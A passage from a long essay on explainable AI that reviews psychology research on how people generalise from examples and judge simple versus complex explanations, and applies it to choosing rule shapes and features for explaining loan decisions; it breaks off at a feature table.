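People also seem to try single features first. In *On the Dominance of Unidimensional Rules in Unsupervised Categorization* (1999), Ashby, Queller and Berretty had people sort lines that varied in length and tilt, without telling them whether they were right. People found the groups when one feature separated them. When the boundary was diagonal, so that sorting correctly required both features, they kept using single-feature rules. They learned the diagonal boundary only in an experiment that gave feedback.

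Ashby and Maddox attribute this difference to two learning systems. People use one to test rules they can state, while the other gradually links what they see to a response and depends on prompt feedback. Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003) tested this by delaying feedback for up to ten seconds. The delay had no effect on learning a single-feature boundary but made people less accurate with a diagonal one.

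Other researchers dispute that this takes two systems. Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012) reproduced the effect of delay, then eliminated it by filling the wait with an image that looked less like the items. That suggests the original image may have interfered with people's memory of the item. In a related experiment, a distracting task had slowed the learning of a single-feature rule more than that of a complex category. Nosofsky and Kruschke (2002) showed that a model with one learning system could produce the same result by assuming only that distraction makes it harder to focus on the relevant feature.

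The dispute is about how people learn a boundary by trial and error, so it leaves open how well readers use a rule they are given. The experiments are more relevant to readers who see only examples. These readers may well guess a single-feature rule even if the model's boundary is diagonal.

Some diagonal boundaries are also easy to state, such as "debt above half of income", where both features are amounts of money. Stripe width and tilt have no common unit, so "wider than it is tilted" means nothing. A half-space that adds age in years to income in thousands should therefore be much harder to explain than one that compares debt with income, even though both use two features.

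### How people generalise from examples

If readers get examples without a radius, they have to choose one themselves. Tenenbaum (1999) studied how people do this in *Bayesian Modeling of Human Concept Learning*. Participants saw dots that stood for healthy people's levels of two substances, such as insulin and cholesterol, and drew the rectangle they thought contained all healthy levels.

Tenenbaum's model considers every rectangle that contains the examples. A large rectangle could have produced many other examples, so it becomes less plausible each time a new one falls in the same small area. In the simplest version, the probability that a new case belongs to the category is

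p = 1 / [(1 + d₁/r₁)(1 + d₂/r₂)]^(n − 1)

where n is the number of examples, r₁ and r₂ are the ranges they span on the two features, and d₁ and d₂ are the distances by which the new case falls outside those ranges.

Suppose an applicant hears of two refusals, at incomes of 30,000 and 40,000, and considers a third person whose debt is within the range of the first two. By this formula, the chance of refusal is still 50% at an income of 50,000. With ten refusals spread over the same range of incomes, it falls to 50% at 40,800. People's rectangles followed the same general pattern, fitting more tightly when there were more examples and extending further when the examples were more spread out.

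The task suggests that two or three examples give readers only a very vague idea of where a rule ends, and that examples from near the edges of the region are more useful than several from the middle. It doesn't show that people prefer boxes, because they had to answer with a rectangle.

People may also judge a new case by its similarity to known ones, without forming a bounded region. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987), Shepard compared a dozen sets of data from people and animals. The tendency to treat a new item like a known one fell roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between them.

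How people judge the distance between two items depends on the features. People can easily attend to some features one at a time, such as size and tilt, and differences in these tend to add up. Other features blend together, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, and for these the straight-line distance fits people's judgments better.

Readers might understand "close to your case" differently depending on how they combine differences in features. Suppose another applicant differs from the reader by 10,000 in income and by 10,000 in debt. The distance is 20,000 if the differences are added, about 14,100 in a straight line, and 10,000 if only the largest difference counts. Income and debt seem easy to consider separately, so readers may add the differences. With a radius of 15,000, they would then exclude an applicant whom a round ball includes. Nobody seems to have tested this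 with loan rules, but the possible misreading is a good reason to give the ranges or a worked example along with the radius.

Nosofsky (1986), in *Attention, Similarity, and the Identification–Categorization Relationship*, tested a similarity model on several category boundaries. The items were semicircles of four sizes, each with a line at one of four angles. One boundary depended on a single feature, another was diagonal, and a third separated the middle items from the outer ones, much as a ball does. Nosofsky measured how often people confused the items and used those confusions to predict how people would sort them.

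The model's predictions were accurate once its attention weights for the two features could vary by task. When a single feature decided the group, nearly all the weight went to that feature. Someone who compares cases by similarity can therefore sort them almost exactly as a one-condition box would.

Only two people took part, each over thousands of trials, and feedback showed them which feature mattered. A reader with one example and no feedback may guess the wrong feature. For instance, an applicant who learns that the bank refused "someone like you" might take this to mean someone of the same age, even if the model uses only debt.

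## Whether people prefer shorter explanations

Shorter rules save the reader time, and designers often assume that people also prefer shorter explanations. Mullins suggests that this may be true, citing Watson and Floridi's *The Explanation Game*.

*The Explanation Game* contains no experiment. It is a formal model with two players. Alice wants to know why a classifier gave a certain output. Bob, who can query the classifier freely, builds a model of it in terms she understands. Alice asks Bob how the output would change if various features changed, until she can predict the answers herself. The explanation then gets three scores:

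- **Accuracy** is the error of Bob's model, compared with the classifier.
- **Simplicity** is the error of Alice's predictions, compared with Bob's model.
- **Relevance** is how much Alice can expect to gain from the best action open to her after the explanation.

Length isn't part of any of these scores. Suppose an applicant applies a box with four conditions correctly 95% of the time, and a half-space with one condition 85% of the time. In this game, the box is the simpler explanation. Watson and Floridi define simplicity this way because they doubt that it means anything apart from a particular person's understanding. Simplicity in this sense is close to what a simulation task measures, so the citation supports making rules that readers can use, but it isn't evidence that readers prefer fewer conditions.

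### One disease or two

The evidence that people like simple explanations comes mainly from psychology. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, describes an early experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall (1993). Participants read that a woman called Cheryl felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. They rated "she is pregnant" above "she has mononucleosis, has stopped exercising and has a virus", whether they were asked how good or how probable the explanations were. However, they may only have been choosing the likelier explanation, because three separate causes seldom coincide and the three-part explanations were also less probable by participants' own estimates.

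Lombrozo used imaginary diseases to separate simplicity from probability. Participants chose the most satisfying explanation for an alien's two symptoms, sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the first, and a Humel infection causes only the second. When participants did not know how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone.

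In the next experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. Tritchet's syndrome affected 50 in every version. In one version, 268 aliens had Morad's disease and 280 had a Humel infection. If these two diseases occur independently, about 100 aliens have both, which makes the two-disease explanation twice as probable as the single-disease one. Two thirds of the students still chose the single disease.

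| Probability of two diseases compared with one | Students who chose one disease |
|---|---|
| One fifteenth | 94% |
| 1.1 times | 89% |
| 1.5 times | 61% |
| 2 times | 67% |
| 10 times | 39% |

Each row comes from only 18 students, so small differences between rows mean little. Across all versions, students chose as if they initially believed that the single disease was about four times as probable as the two diseases together. By that estimate, the frequencies would have to favour two diseases by about four to one before half of the students switched. Most could do the mathematics, since 69% correctly solved a problem that required the same multiplication.

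The preference mostly disappeared when Lombrozo did the multiplication for participants. At a ratio of 1.5, only 17% of those told that 73 aliens had both of the other diseases chose the single disease, compared with 61% of those who had to work this number out. People therefore seem to use simplicity in place of a probability they can't easily work out.

The explanation people choose can also affect what they remember. In another experiment, students watched a series of screens showing which aliens had each disease. When two diseases were twice as probable as one, students who still chose the single disease as the explanation later estimated that 19% of aliens had it. The other students estimated 8%, and the true figure was 7%.

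### Which causes count

Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, showed that people don't simply count the causes in an explanation. Suppose Billy is tired and has lost weight. He might have insomnia and a poor appetite that arose independently, or depression might have caused both the insomnia and the poor appetite. The second explanation names three causes instead of two, but leaves only one unexplained.

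With alien diseases arranged in this way, 83% of participants chose the longer explanation. In a second arrangement, the extra disease only added a link to a chain, so both explanations left one cause unexplained, and 44% chose the longer one, not reliably different from half. Only 36 people remained in this experiment after attention checks, but another with 291 people produced the same pattern. Those 291 had also seen how often the diseases occurred together, so assumptions about frequency can't easily account for the result.

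The preference for simple explanations also depends on how causes combine. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults preferred one cause to two most strongly when there were two independent effects to explain, as in Lombrozo's experiments. The preference was modest when two causes had to act together to produce one effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement. A box most resembles the case where causes act together, because all its conditions must hold to guarantee one label.

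### When people want more detail

Instead of alien diseases, Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2017) used explanations closer to what people usually read. These were answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers expected people to think less of the more complex answers. According to Improbable Research's *People’s preferences for complex explanations (new study)* (2017), they found a preference for complexity.

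Forum answers differ in many ways, and the longer ones may just be better informed. The researchers therefore ran a controlled follow-up, described in the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*. Some participants read an explanation with one possible mechanism, and others read one that combined two. People preferred the combined version. Perceived expertise also affected how good an explanation seemed, so detail may appeal partly because it makes the writer sound knowledgeable.

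Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. An explanation should be probable before one looks at the evidence, and should also fit it. They propose that people take simplicity as a sign of this prior probability and complexity as a sign of fit.

In one experiment, a group of participants judged whether a randomly chosen elf with two symptoms was more likely to have one disease that could cause both, or two diseases that could cause one each. On a scale from −5 (one disease) to 5 (two diseases), their average answer was −2.19. Another group judged whether an elf with the one disease or an elf with the two diseases was more likely to develop both symptoms, and their average was 1.41. Neither group was given any figures, so the number of diseases affected the two judgments in opposite directions.

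The preference for one disease was also weaker when diseases often caused their symptoms (averaging between −3.00 and −2.48 on the same scale) than when they always did (−3.81). Most Anchors rules allow some errors, so readers might likewise take an extra condition as a sign that a rule fits better, even if it doesn't raise fidelity. This is a guess, because Johnson and colleagues didn't test rules.

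Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, suggest that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. If this applies to explanations of classifiers' decisions, a rule with one condition might satisfy a customer who asks about an overdraft fee but seem superficial to someone whose mortgage application failed.

### Longer and shorter rules compared

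Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, tested the preference for shorter explanations on rules themselves. They call a rule plausible if people are likely to accept it, and comprehensible if people make few mistakes when applying it. Their experiments measured only plausibility.

The researchers generated 158 pairs of rules, each with a longer and a shorter rule that mostly had similar coverage and accuracy. The rules predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, the quality of life in a city, critics' ratings of a film and a country's traffic accident rate. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible based on its smell, while the long one used its gill size, stalk surface, number of rings and spore colour.

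Paid online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada chose the more plausible rule in each pair and said whether their preference was weak or strong. They could also state no preference. Fürnkranz and colleagues picked topics on which people would have intuitions but couldn't reliably tell whether a rule was true.

The table shows the correlation, measured by Kendall's tau, between how much longer a rule was and how much people preferred it. Tau runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if people favoured longer rules.

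| Dataset | Rule pairs | Judgments | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |

Across the 1,002 judgments, people found longer rules more plausible on two datasets and had no reliable preference on the other two. The largest correlation comes from only ten pairs of rules. The analysis also treated the judgments as independent, although each person gave about four and several people judged each pair, so the p-values are probably too small. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people don't generally prefer short rules than that they prefer long ones.

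The mushroom data also illustrate why a long rule might appeal. One learning method produced the rule "if the smell is foul, the mushroom is poisonous", which covers 2,160 mushrooms. Another produced a rule with five conditions: a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. It covers 2,192 mushrooms, and neither rule covers any edible ones. The short rule gives a quick test, while the long one describes what the mushrooms look like. Its extra conditions don't reduce coverage, because these features tend to occur together.

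### Why longer rules seemed more plausible

Some participants may have misread "and". In "he invited friends and colleagues", "and" combines two groups, but in a rule it keeps only the cases that belong to both. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants, who first had to pass a test of whether they understood this. The correlation for quality of living fell from 0.20 to −0.03, and the one for mushrooms fell from 0.37 to 0.28.

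Misreading could therefore explain the first result but not all of the second. But the stricter test also excluded many more people (31% and 44%, compared with 11% and 13% before), so the remaining participants may have differed in other ways. Writing each condition as a full clause, such as "you earn under 50,000 and you owe more than 25,000", should reduce misreading.

A related explanation is the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1983), participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Added conditions can make a rule more convincing in the same way. But preferring a longer rule isn't always a mistake, because an added condition can raise fidelity.

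**Stated accuracy.** In a third experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues told people how many films each rule covered and how many of those it got right. The correlation between accuracy and preference rose from 0.00 to 0.24. The number of films covered still made no reliable difference, even though an accuracy figure based on fewer films is less trustworthy. For example, the rule that English-language films are bad was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. When limited to films from 2010, it was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. With only 55 films, chance could easily shift the second figure by seven percentage points.

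A bank that prints both fidelity and coverage next to a rule should therefore expect many readers to look only at fidelity. Those readers would favour rules like the tiny box on the loan sheet, which is always right but covers almost nobody.

People also rated how relevant individual conditions seemed. For quality of living, preference for a rule correlated at 0.31 with the relevance of its most relevant condition. For mushrooms, people also rated whole features, such as the shape of the cap, and preference correlated at 0.27 with the relevance of a rule's most relevant feature. One convincing condition may be enough to make people prefer a rule, and a longer rule has more chances to include one. The correlation didn't hold for traffic accidents, where the conditions mostly named groups of countries. A final experiment tested for a preference for well-known concepts, using links between Wikipedia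 articles to estimate how well known each one was, and found no reliable effect.

### Doctors and other informed readers

People who know a subject may prefer longer explanations. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred a naive Bayes classifier's explanations, which listed every feature with a weight for or against the diagnosis.

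The doctors' two options differed in shape as well as length, so their preference is weaker evidence for longer rules than it is often taken to be. A path through a tree is a box, while a list of weights for and against a diagnosis is much closer to a half-space. The doctors may have wanted to see the evidence against a diagnosis, which a box doesn't show, and not just a longer list of conditions.

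Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked the same 100 students to rate how understandable models were for two datasets. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the students rated larger models as more understandable for data about labour, which they probably knew something about, and smaller models as more understandable for data on fitting contact lenses. Prior knowledge is a reasonable explanation for the difference, but the datasets may differ in many other ways.

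Extra detail also has to be informative. *Explainable agency* (2024) compared 18 pairs of explanations from a system that makes judgments about the weather, such as whether there is a heat wave. Participants rated the more complex explanation reliably higher in 10 pairs. But when the shorter version mainly left out restatements of known facts, the ratings didn't differ reliably. Designers can probably remove repetition from a rule without making people like it less.

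Participants in *EUCA* (2021) disagreed about rule length. One felt that short rules might be too imprecise to be satisfying. A few others wanted long rules trimmed, and suggested showing only the top levels, or only the part that applied to their own house, with more detail on request.

### Liking an explanation and being helped by it

A plausible rule may still be a poor explanation of a classifier. In the experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues, participants judged whether rules about mushrooms and cities seemed true, without reference to any classifier's decisions. If a bank's model relies on something odd, such as the time of day an application arrives, a faithful rule will look implausible. Choosing rules by plausibility would then hide this reliance from an auditor who needs to find it.

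In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Longer rules might have the same effect on readers.

Leaving things out also has drawbacks. Kulesza and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, varied how truthful and complete a music recommender's explanations were. More complete explanations helped people understand how the recommender worked, while very inaccurate ones took more effort and lost people's trust. A single box can be perfectly truthful and still very incomplete, because it covers only part of what the classifier does. Showing a second box does more to make the explanation complete than adding conditions to the first, which usually shrinks its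 coverage.

### Causes and conditions

The disease experiments are weak evidence about whether people prefer shorter boxes, because a disease is a guess about the alien, while the conditions in a box are facts the applicant already knows. Each extra disease is one more guess that has to be right, so an explanation with two diseases is often less probable than an explanation with one. An applicant who earns 40,000 and owes 30,000 certainly meets both conditions of the loan rule, and adding a third condition that the applicant also meets wouldn't make the explanation any less certain.

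Several conditions can also share one cause. Someone who loses a job may soon have a low income, high debt and a missed payment. By Pacer and Lombrozo's measure, a rule with these three conditions might seem simple to a reader who knows about the job loss. But the bank shouldn't add the job loss to the rule to make it more satisfying unless the classifier uses it.

A designer therefore has little reason to shorten a box just to make it more appealing. If two boxes have the same fidelity and coverage, the shorter one is still the better default, because each extra condition takes a few seconds to check. But these experiments give no reason to drop a condition that substantially raises fidelity just for appeal, or to add one that only makes the rule look thorough.

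A short rule can be shown with extra information for readers who want a fuller picture. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a method by Gamberger and Lavrač (2003) that lists "supporting factors" next to a rule. These are features that differ strongly between the labels but aren't among the rule's conditions. Medical experts found that they made rules more plausible. A bank could keep its rule to two conditions and add underneath, "Most applicants in this group have also missed a payment, but this rule does not depend on it."

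## Including the features a person cares about

Two rules can have the same length, coverage and fidelity but mention different features. An applicant who has just paid off a car loan will probably want to know about debt, and even a short rule about postcodes won't help with that.

Research on how people explain things to each other gives some guidance on which features to mention. Miller (2018) reviews this work for designers of AI systems in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. A main finding is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The philosopher Peter Lipton calls the actual event the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". In his account, a good answer names a cause of the fact that is missing from the history of the foil.

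Miller's example is a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. If someone asks why it labelled a picture a beetle rather than a spider, "it has six legs" is a good answer because spiders have eight. If they ask why it didn't label it a fly, the same answer is useless because flies also have six legs, so the explanation has to mention another feature, such as the number of eyes.

The loan applicant who earns 40,000 and owes 30,000 might similarly compare the refusal with a friend's approval. Suppose the rule is "income below 50,000, debt above 25,000". If the friend also earns 40,000 but owes 15,000, the condition on debt explains the different outcomes. If the friend owes 30,000 but earns 70,000, the condition on income does. A box with perfect fidelity never contains an approved applicant, so any approved friend must fail at least one of its conditions. A rule that allows errors may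 not show any difference between the two applicants. For example, "debt above 10,000" is also true of the friend who owes 15,000.

### Which causes people mention

People explaining an event rarely list every cause. Miller describes a story about a fatal car accident that is only a few paragraphs long but has a causal chain of over 20 events and 30 causes. Anyone explaining the accident would mention only a few of these causes.

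People often mention a cause because it is unusual. Hilton and Slugoski give the example of the space shuttle Challenger's explosion in 1986. The explosion needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals are the better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch. A rule should therefore mention features that make the case unusual. "Income below 99,000" is true of nearly everyone on the loan sheet, so the applicant learns almost nothing from it.

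People also focus on causes that someone could have controlled. Girotto and colleagues gave participants a story about a man who came home late, after four events delayed him, and found his wife unconscious. She later died. When participants imagined how things could have gone differently, they overwhelmingly changed his decision to stop at a bar rather than events outside his control, such as abnormal traffic. For a loan applicant, this favours a rule about debt over a rule about age.

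Relevance depends on what the listener already knows. Hilton treats an explanation as part of a conversation, in which the speaker tries to fill a gap in the listener's knowledge. Slugoski and colleagues tested this with a police report about a schoolboy who had assaulted someone. Participants explained the assault to a listener who knew about either the boy or the circumstances of the fight, and they tended to mention what the listener didn't know. So two people may need different rules for the same decision.

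Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, turn some of these findings into a procedure for smart homes. If a lamp is on when the user expected it to be off, their software looks for changes that would have kept it off. It generally discards changes the user can't make, then ranks the rest on four criteria, including how unusual the current state is. In a 17-person study, participants preferred plain causes when they were in a hurry and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem. The sample is very small, but the result fits the view that the best explanation depends on why someone is asking.

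### What each shape allows

A box can leave out a feature by setting no limit on it, but a ball always involves every feature. Half-spaces and polytopes can leave out a feature by giving it a weight of zero, but a program that searches for the best weights may not give zero to the features the reader wants to ignore.

Suppose a classifier gives label 1 if either of two features is at most 0.5. Both features run from 0 to 1, and inputs are spread evenly over this square. The case to explain has a value of 0.3 for both features.

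| Rule | Features involved | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature at most 0.5 | First | 50% | 100% |
| Second feature at most 0.5 | Second | 50% | 100% |
| Average of the two features at most 0.5 | Both | 50% | 100% |
| Within 0.28 of the case | Both | 25% | 100% |

The two boxes have the same length, coverage and fidelity, so the reader can choose the one that uses the feature they care about. The ball uses both features and covers half as much.

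The half-space in the third row is one of infinitely many that do equally well. The rule can require any weighted average of the two features to be 0.5 or less, as long as no weight is negative. It makes no errors, because the average can't be 0.5 or less unless at least one feature is. It covers exactly half of the square, because its edge passes through the centre. A program could therefore return a rule that gives 90% of the weight to the first feature and 10% to the second, and someone who cares only about the first feature would still have to look up both.

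A polytope can have this problem in each of its conditions. Labbaf and colleagues avoid it by fixing the unwanted features at the case's own values, but the rule then covers far fewer people.

Interviews with doctors also suggest that a ball is a poor choice for readers who care about particular features. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, cite a study in which ten clinicians valued importance scores for drawing attention to specific characteristics of a patient. They found examples less helpful because these depend on what counts as similar, and patients who seem similar can have very different outcomes. Stating the ball's radius would define what the rule counts as similar, but it wouldn't show a doctor which characteristic to look at.

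### When insisting on a feature has a cost

Only a third of the inputs with label 1 have both features at or below 0.5. For the rest, we can't freely choose which feature the explanation uses. If an input has 0.3 on the first feature and 0.8 on the second, "first feature at most 0.5" still works, but a reader might insist that the explanation include the second feature.

If the rule may use only the second feature, the most faithful single condition is "second feature at most 0.8", which is right for 81% of the inputs it covers. If it may use both features, "first feature at most 0.5, second feature at least 0.6" is always right, but this rule is twice as long as the original, and its second condition only reduces coverage, from 50% of inputs to 20%.

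An irrelevant condition in a rule can also mislead readers. Miller describes an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger in which participants predicted the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Their predictions became less extreme when the description also included irrelevant facts about the student. In a later experiment, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts were chosen at random. People seem to assume that a speaker mentions something because it matters, so readers will probably assume the same about a condition in a rule.

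Requiring an explanation to include a particular feature can make it longer and less general, even when the feature matters. In Izza and colleagues' grading example, a student with full marks in everything can get an A through the project alone or through the quiz and exam together. A student who asks about the exam needs the second explanation, which is longer and covers far fewer students.

### Checking whether any explanation contains a feature

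In *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) study how to tell in advance whether a request can succeed. For a given decision, they call a feature necessary if every abductive explanation contains it, relevant if at least one does, and irrelevant if none does. For the loan applicant, income and debt are both necessary. For the student with full marks, the project, quiz and exam are relevant but not necessary, and homework is irrelevant.

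The software can check whether a feature is necessary with a single test. It fixes every other feature at its value in the case and lets this one vary. If the label can change, every abductive explanation must include the feature. Otherwise, the other features are enough to guarantee the label, so at least one abductive explanation leaves this feature out.

Relevance is harder to check because the software may have to try many combinations of features. Huang and colleagues report a fast method for single decision trees but prove that the problem is NP-hard for monotonic classifiers, which means no known method is fast in every case. The problem may be even harder for random forests and neural networks, where testing just one combination can take a long search.

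As a shortcut, the software can first look for any set of features that guarantees the label but stops doing so when the wanted feature is removed. Every abductive explanation inside that set must contain the wanted feature. For the student who asks about the exam, "quiz, exam and homework" is such a set, because these three marks guarantee an A but quiz and homework alone don't.

For a monotonic classifier, the search works as follows:

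1. A solver proposes a set of features that includes the wanted one.
2. The software fixes these features at the case's values. It sets all the others to their lowest values and then to their highest. If the two labels differ, the set is too small, and the solver must include at least one of the missing features next time.
3. If the labels agree, the software also frees the wanted feature and repeats the test. If the labels now differ, the feature is relevant and the search ends.
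4. If they still agree, the set doesn't need the wanted feature. The solver must drop at least one of the other features next time.
5. If the solver runs out of sets, the feature is irrelevant.

Huang and colleagues tried this on monotonic neural networks for five datasets, with 200 randomly chosen cases and features for each. The average time per question ranged from 1.4 to 8.3 seconds, and the slowest question took 40 seconds. Depending on the dataset, between 35% and 74% of the features were relevant, so someone who asked about a random feature would often learn that no abductive explanation contains it. A related method for logical circuits with 183 to 513 features averaged under 25 seconds, but one question took almost 16 minutes.

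A feature is "irrelevant" here if no abductive explanation contains it, and abductive explanations fix features at exact values. Such a feature can still be useful in a box, which allows ranges. For the student with full marks, the rule "quiz at least 8.9, exam at least 9.45, homework at least 6.7" guarantees an A and covers about 0.2% of students. A student who asks about homework could therefore get a rule in which homework helps guarantee the grade.

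### Searching by preference

There may be far too many explanations to show a reader all of them. Audemard and colleagues (2022), in *On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests*, prove that even a small decision tree can have exponentially many shortest explanations for one case. They therefore let the reader state preferences, in one of four forms:

- **A list of allowed features.** A patient might exclude technical medical terms, for example.
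- **A constraint.** The explanation must satisfy a logical condition, such as one that reflects a regulation.
- **A ranking.** The reader sorts features into tiers, and the software avoids the least wanted tier first.
- **Weights.** Each feature has a cost, and the software looks for the explanation with the lowest total.

For random forests, the software looks for feature values that guarantee the label in more than half of the trees, which also guarantees the forest's label. Such an explanation is fast to find, but it may contain values that the forest as a whole doesn't need. A version of the usual deletion method is enough for the first three forms of preference. With a list of allowed features, for instance, the software removes all the others and checks whether a majority of trees still guarantee the label. Weights make the problem NP-hard, so Audemard and colleagues use an optimisation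 solver.

A feature that a person cares about can be deleted even if the software tests it last. Suppose the software takes the student with full marks and tries deleting the homework, quiz, project and exam marks in that order, to protect the exam. It deletes the homework and quiz marks because the project mark guarantees an A. It keeps the project mark because the exam mark alone isn't enough, then deletes the exam mark because the project mark is enough. The resulting explanation is "project 10", which doesn't mention the exam. A constraint could force the software to keep the exam mark, but the explanation wouldn't need it. Finding an explanation that needs the exam mark requires the relevance search.

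Audemard and colleagues tested weights on 22 datasets, with up to 250 cases from each and a limit of 60 seconds per case. In a divorce dataset, cases had an average of 42 equally short explanations. With unequal weights, the average number of best explanations fell to between 1.0 and 1.2. In a student placement dataset, it fell from 51 to between 1.2 and 1.4.

These averages leave out cases where the solver ran out of time. The weights came from measures of feature importance and from how common the words in a feature's name are, not from readers. Unequal weights will break most ties whatever they stand for, so the smaller numbers don't show that the remaining explanations suited anyone. For some forests, the solver also often failed to find a best explanation. On a dataset about startups, it found one for at most 57 of 250 cases, though it always found an approximate one.

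PyXAI's *Preferences* describes a library that lets users weight features or exclude them. Bounia et al. (2023) search for several different preferred explanations of a decision tree to serve users whose priorities differ.

A preference for certain features can conflict with the goal of high coverage. Cooper and Amgoud's coverage test keeps "is a woman" and drops "is pregnant", which would be unhelpful to someone who had asked about pregnancy.

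### Experiments in which readers had a say

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, tested whether people do better with explanations that match what they consider relevant. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that highlighted the ten words that most influenced its prediction. The researchers trained the AI on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it was wrong on half of the 20 reviews in the task.

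The first experiment had 118 participants. Before the task, two of the three groups worked through ten other reviews. One group picked the words they considered important, and the other said whether they agreed with the AI's highlights. A small model learned each person's preferences from these answers. During the task, it greyed out highlighted words that the person would probably consider irrelevant. The second experiment, with 161 participants, used preferences from a panel of similar people instead.

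Lai and colleagues found evidence that selective explanations improved decisions and made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. People also consistently felt that they understood the AI better. Those who gave their own input found the AI more useful, but their workload increased.

Part of the benefit seems to come just from giving input. The groups that gave input had also practised on ten reviews that the control group never saw. The task is a poor measure of comprehension, because people can get better at judging reviews without learning how the AI works. For example, greying out words like "the" might help them notice words like "terrible".

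Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, studied counterfactuals that users could shape. In their online game, players chose combinations of leaves to keep an alien healthy. Of 101 participants, 70 completed the experiment. The 24 in the control group received no explanations, and the other 46 received suggestions from one of two methods, UFCE or DiCE. Players with UFCE performed better and reported more satisfaction and trust. They also relied on the suggestions significantly more than players with DiCE did.

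This is limited evidence for user feedback. Both methods let players customise the suggestions, so that ability alone can't explain the difference between them. The control group had neither feedback nor explanations, so comparing it with the UFCE group doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of explanations.

The type of feature may matter as well as the reader's interest in it. Warren, Byrne and Keane (2023) studied this with a simulated app that judged whether people who had been drinking were safe to drive. In their first experiment, the 127 participants understood explanations about categorical features, such as gender, more readily than those about continuous features, such as body weight. Participants were more accurate in a later experiment when the researchers turned continuous features into categories.

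A box does something similar, because "debt above 25,000" divides applicants into two groups, while a ball or half-space keeps the exact amounts. This could be another advantage of boxes, although the experiments didn't compare shapes. It also suggests choosing the box with the categorical feature when two boxes are otherwise equal and the reader has no preference.

### What a tailored rule can hide

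Choosing features to suit the reader can conceal the one that matters most. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who owes more than 25,000 and also everyone over 60. A 65-year-old who owes 30,000 asks what to change. The bank replies, "We refuse everyone who owes more than 25,000." This rule has perfect fidelity, so a fidelity test would not detect that it leaves out age. The applicant pays off 10,000 and applies again, and the bank refuses again because of age.

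Following the advice to mention only things people can change may leave out features that matter to them. Audemard and colleagues suggest looking for another explanation if the first one tells a refused applicant that they are over fifty, since nobody can change their age. But age is often a protected attribute, and an applicant may need to know about it to challenge the decision.

Audemard and colleagues also recommend leaving protected attributes out of explanations whenever possible. They argue that this can expose bias, because a decision is biased if every explanation of it has to mention a protected attribute. This works for a 65-year-old who owes 20,000, because only age can explain the refusal, but fails for the 65-year-old who owes 30,000, because debt alone is a sufficient explanation.

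The relevance test suits this purpose better, and Huang and colleagues cite sensitive features as one reason for developing it. Age occurs in at least one abductive explanation for each of the two 65-year-olds, so the test would flag both decisions. It would not flag the refusal of a 40-year-old who owes 30,000, although the same model made that decision. An auditor therefore has to include people over 60 in the sample. The test would also miss a model that uses a stand-in for the protected attribute, such as a postcode, unless the auditor tests that feature too.

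Another solution is to show the less relevant features without emphasising them. Lai and colleagues greyed words out instead of removing them because hiding them would lose information about how the model works. A bank could give the rule the applicant asked for and then add, "We also refuse everyone over 60, and this applies to you." The extra sentence takes a few seconds to read and could save the applicant from making a pointless second application.

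It also matters who sets the preferences. Miller notes that explainers and their audiences can have different goals, and suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to win trust. A bank with that aim would have a reason to mention debt and omit age. Readers should therefore set the preferences themselves, and their preferences should determine which rule comes first without removing any rule that involves a protected attribute.

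## Choosing a shape for a given model and reader

A designer choosing between a box, a ball and a half-space needs to know what the reader wants to do with the rule and the shape of the model's decision boundary near the case being explained. The loan refusal below shows how to find out both. The bank, its model and the figures are fictitious.

### One refusal from start to finish

The applicant wants to know what would get a loan approved, which is a counterfactual task. The bank's model uses six features, and applicants' values for each feature are spread evenly over its range and are independent of their values for the others.

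| Feature | Range | Applicant | Decision changes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | 0–100,000 | 36,000 | 50,000 |
| Existing debt | 0–50,000 | 30,000 | 16,000 |
| Loan requested | 0–50,000 | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| Age | 20–70 | 45 | never |
| Years in current job | 0–20 | 10 | never |
| Years at current address | 0–20 | 10 | never |

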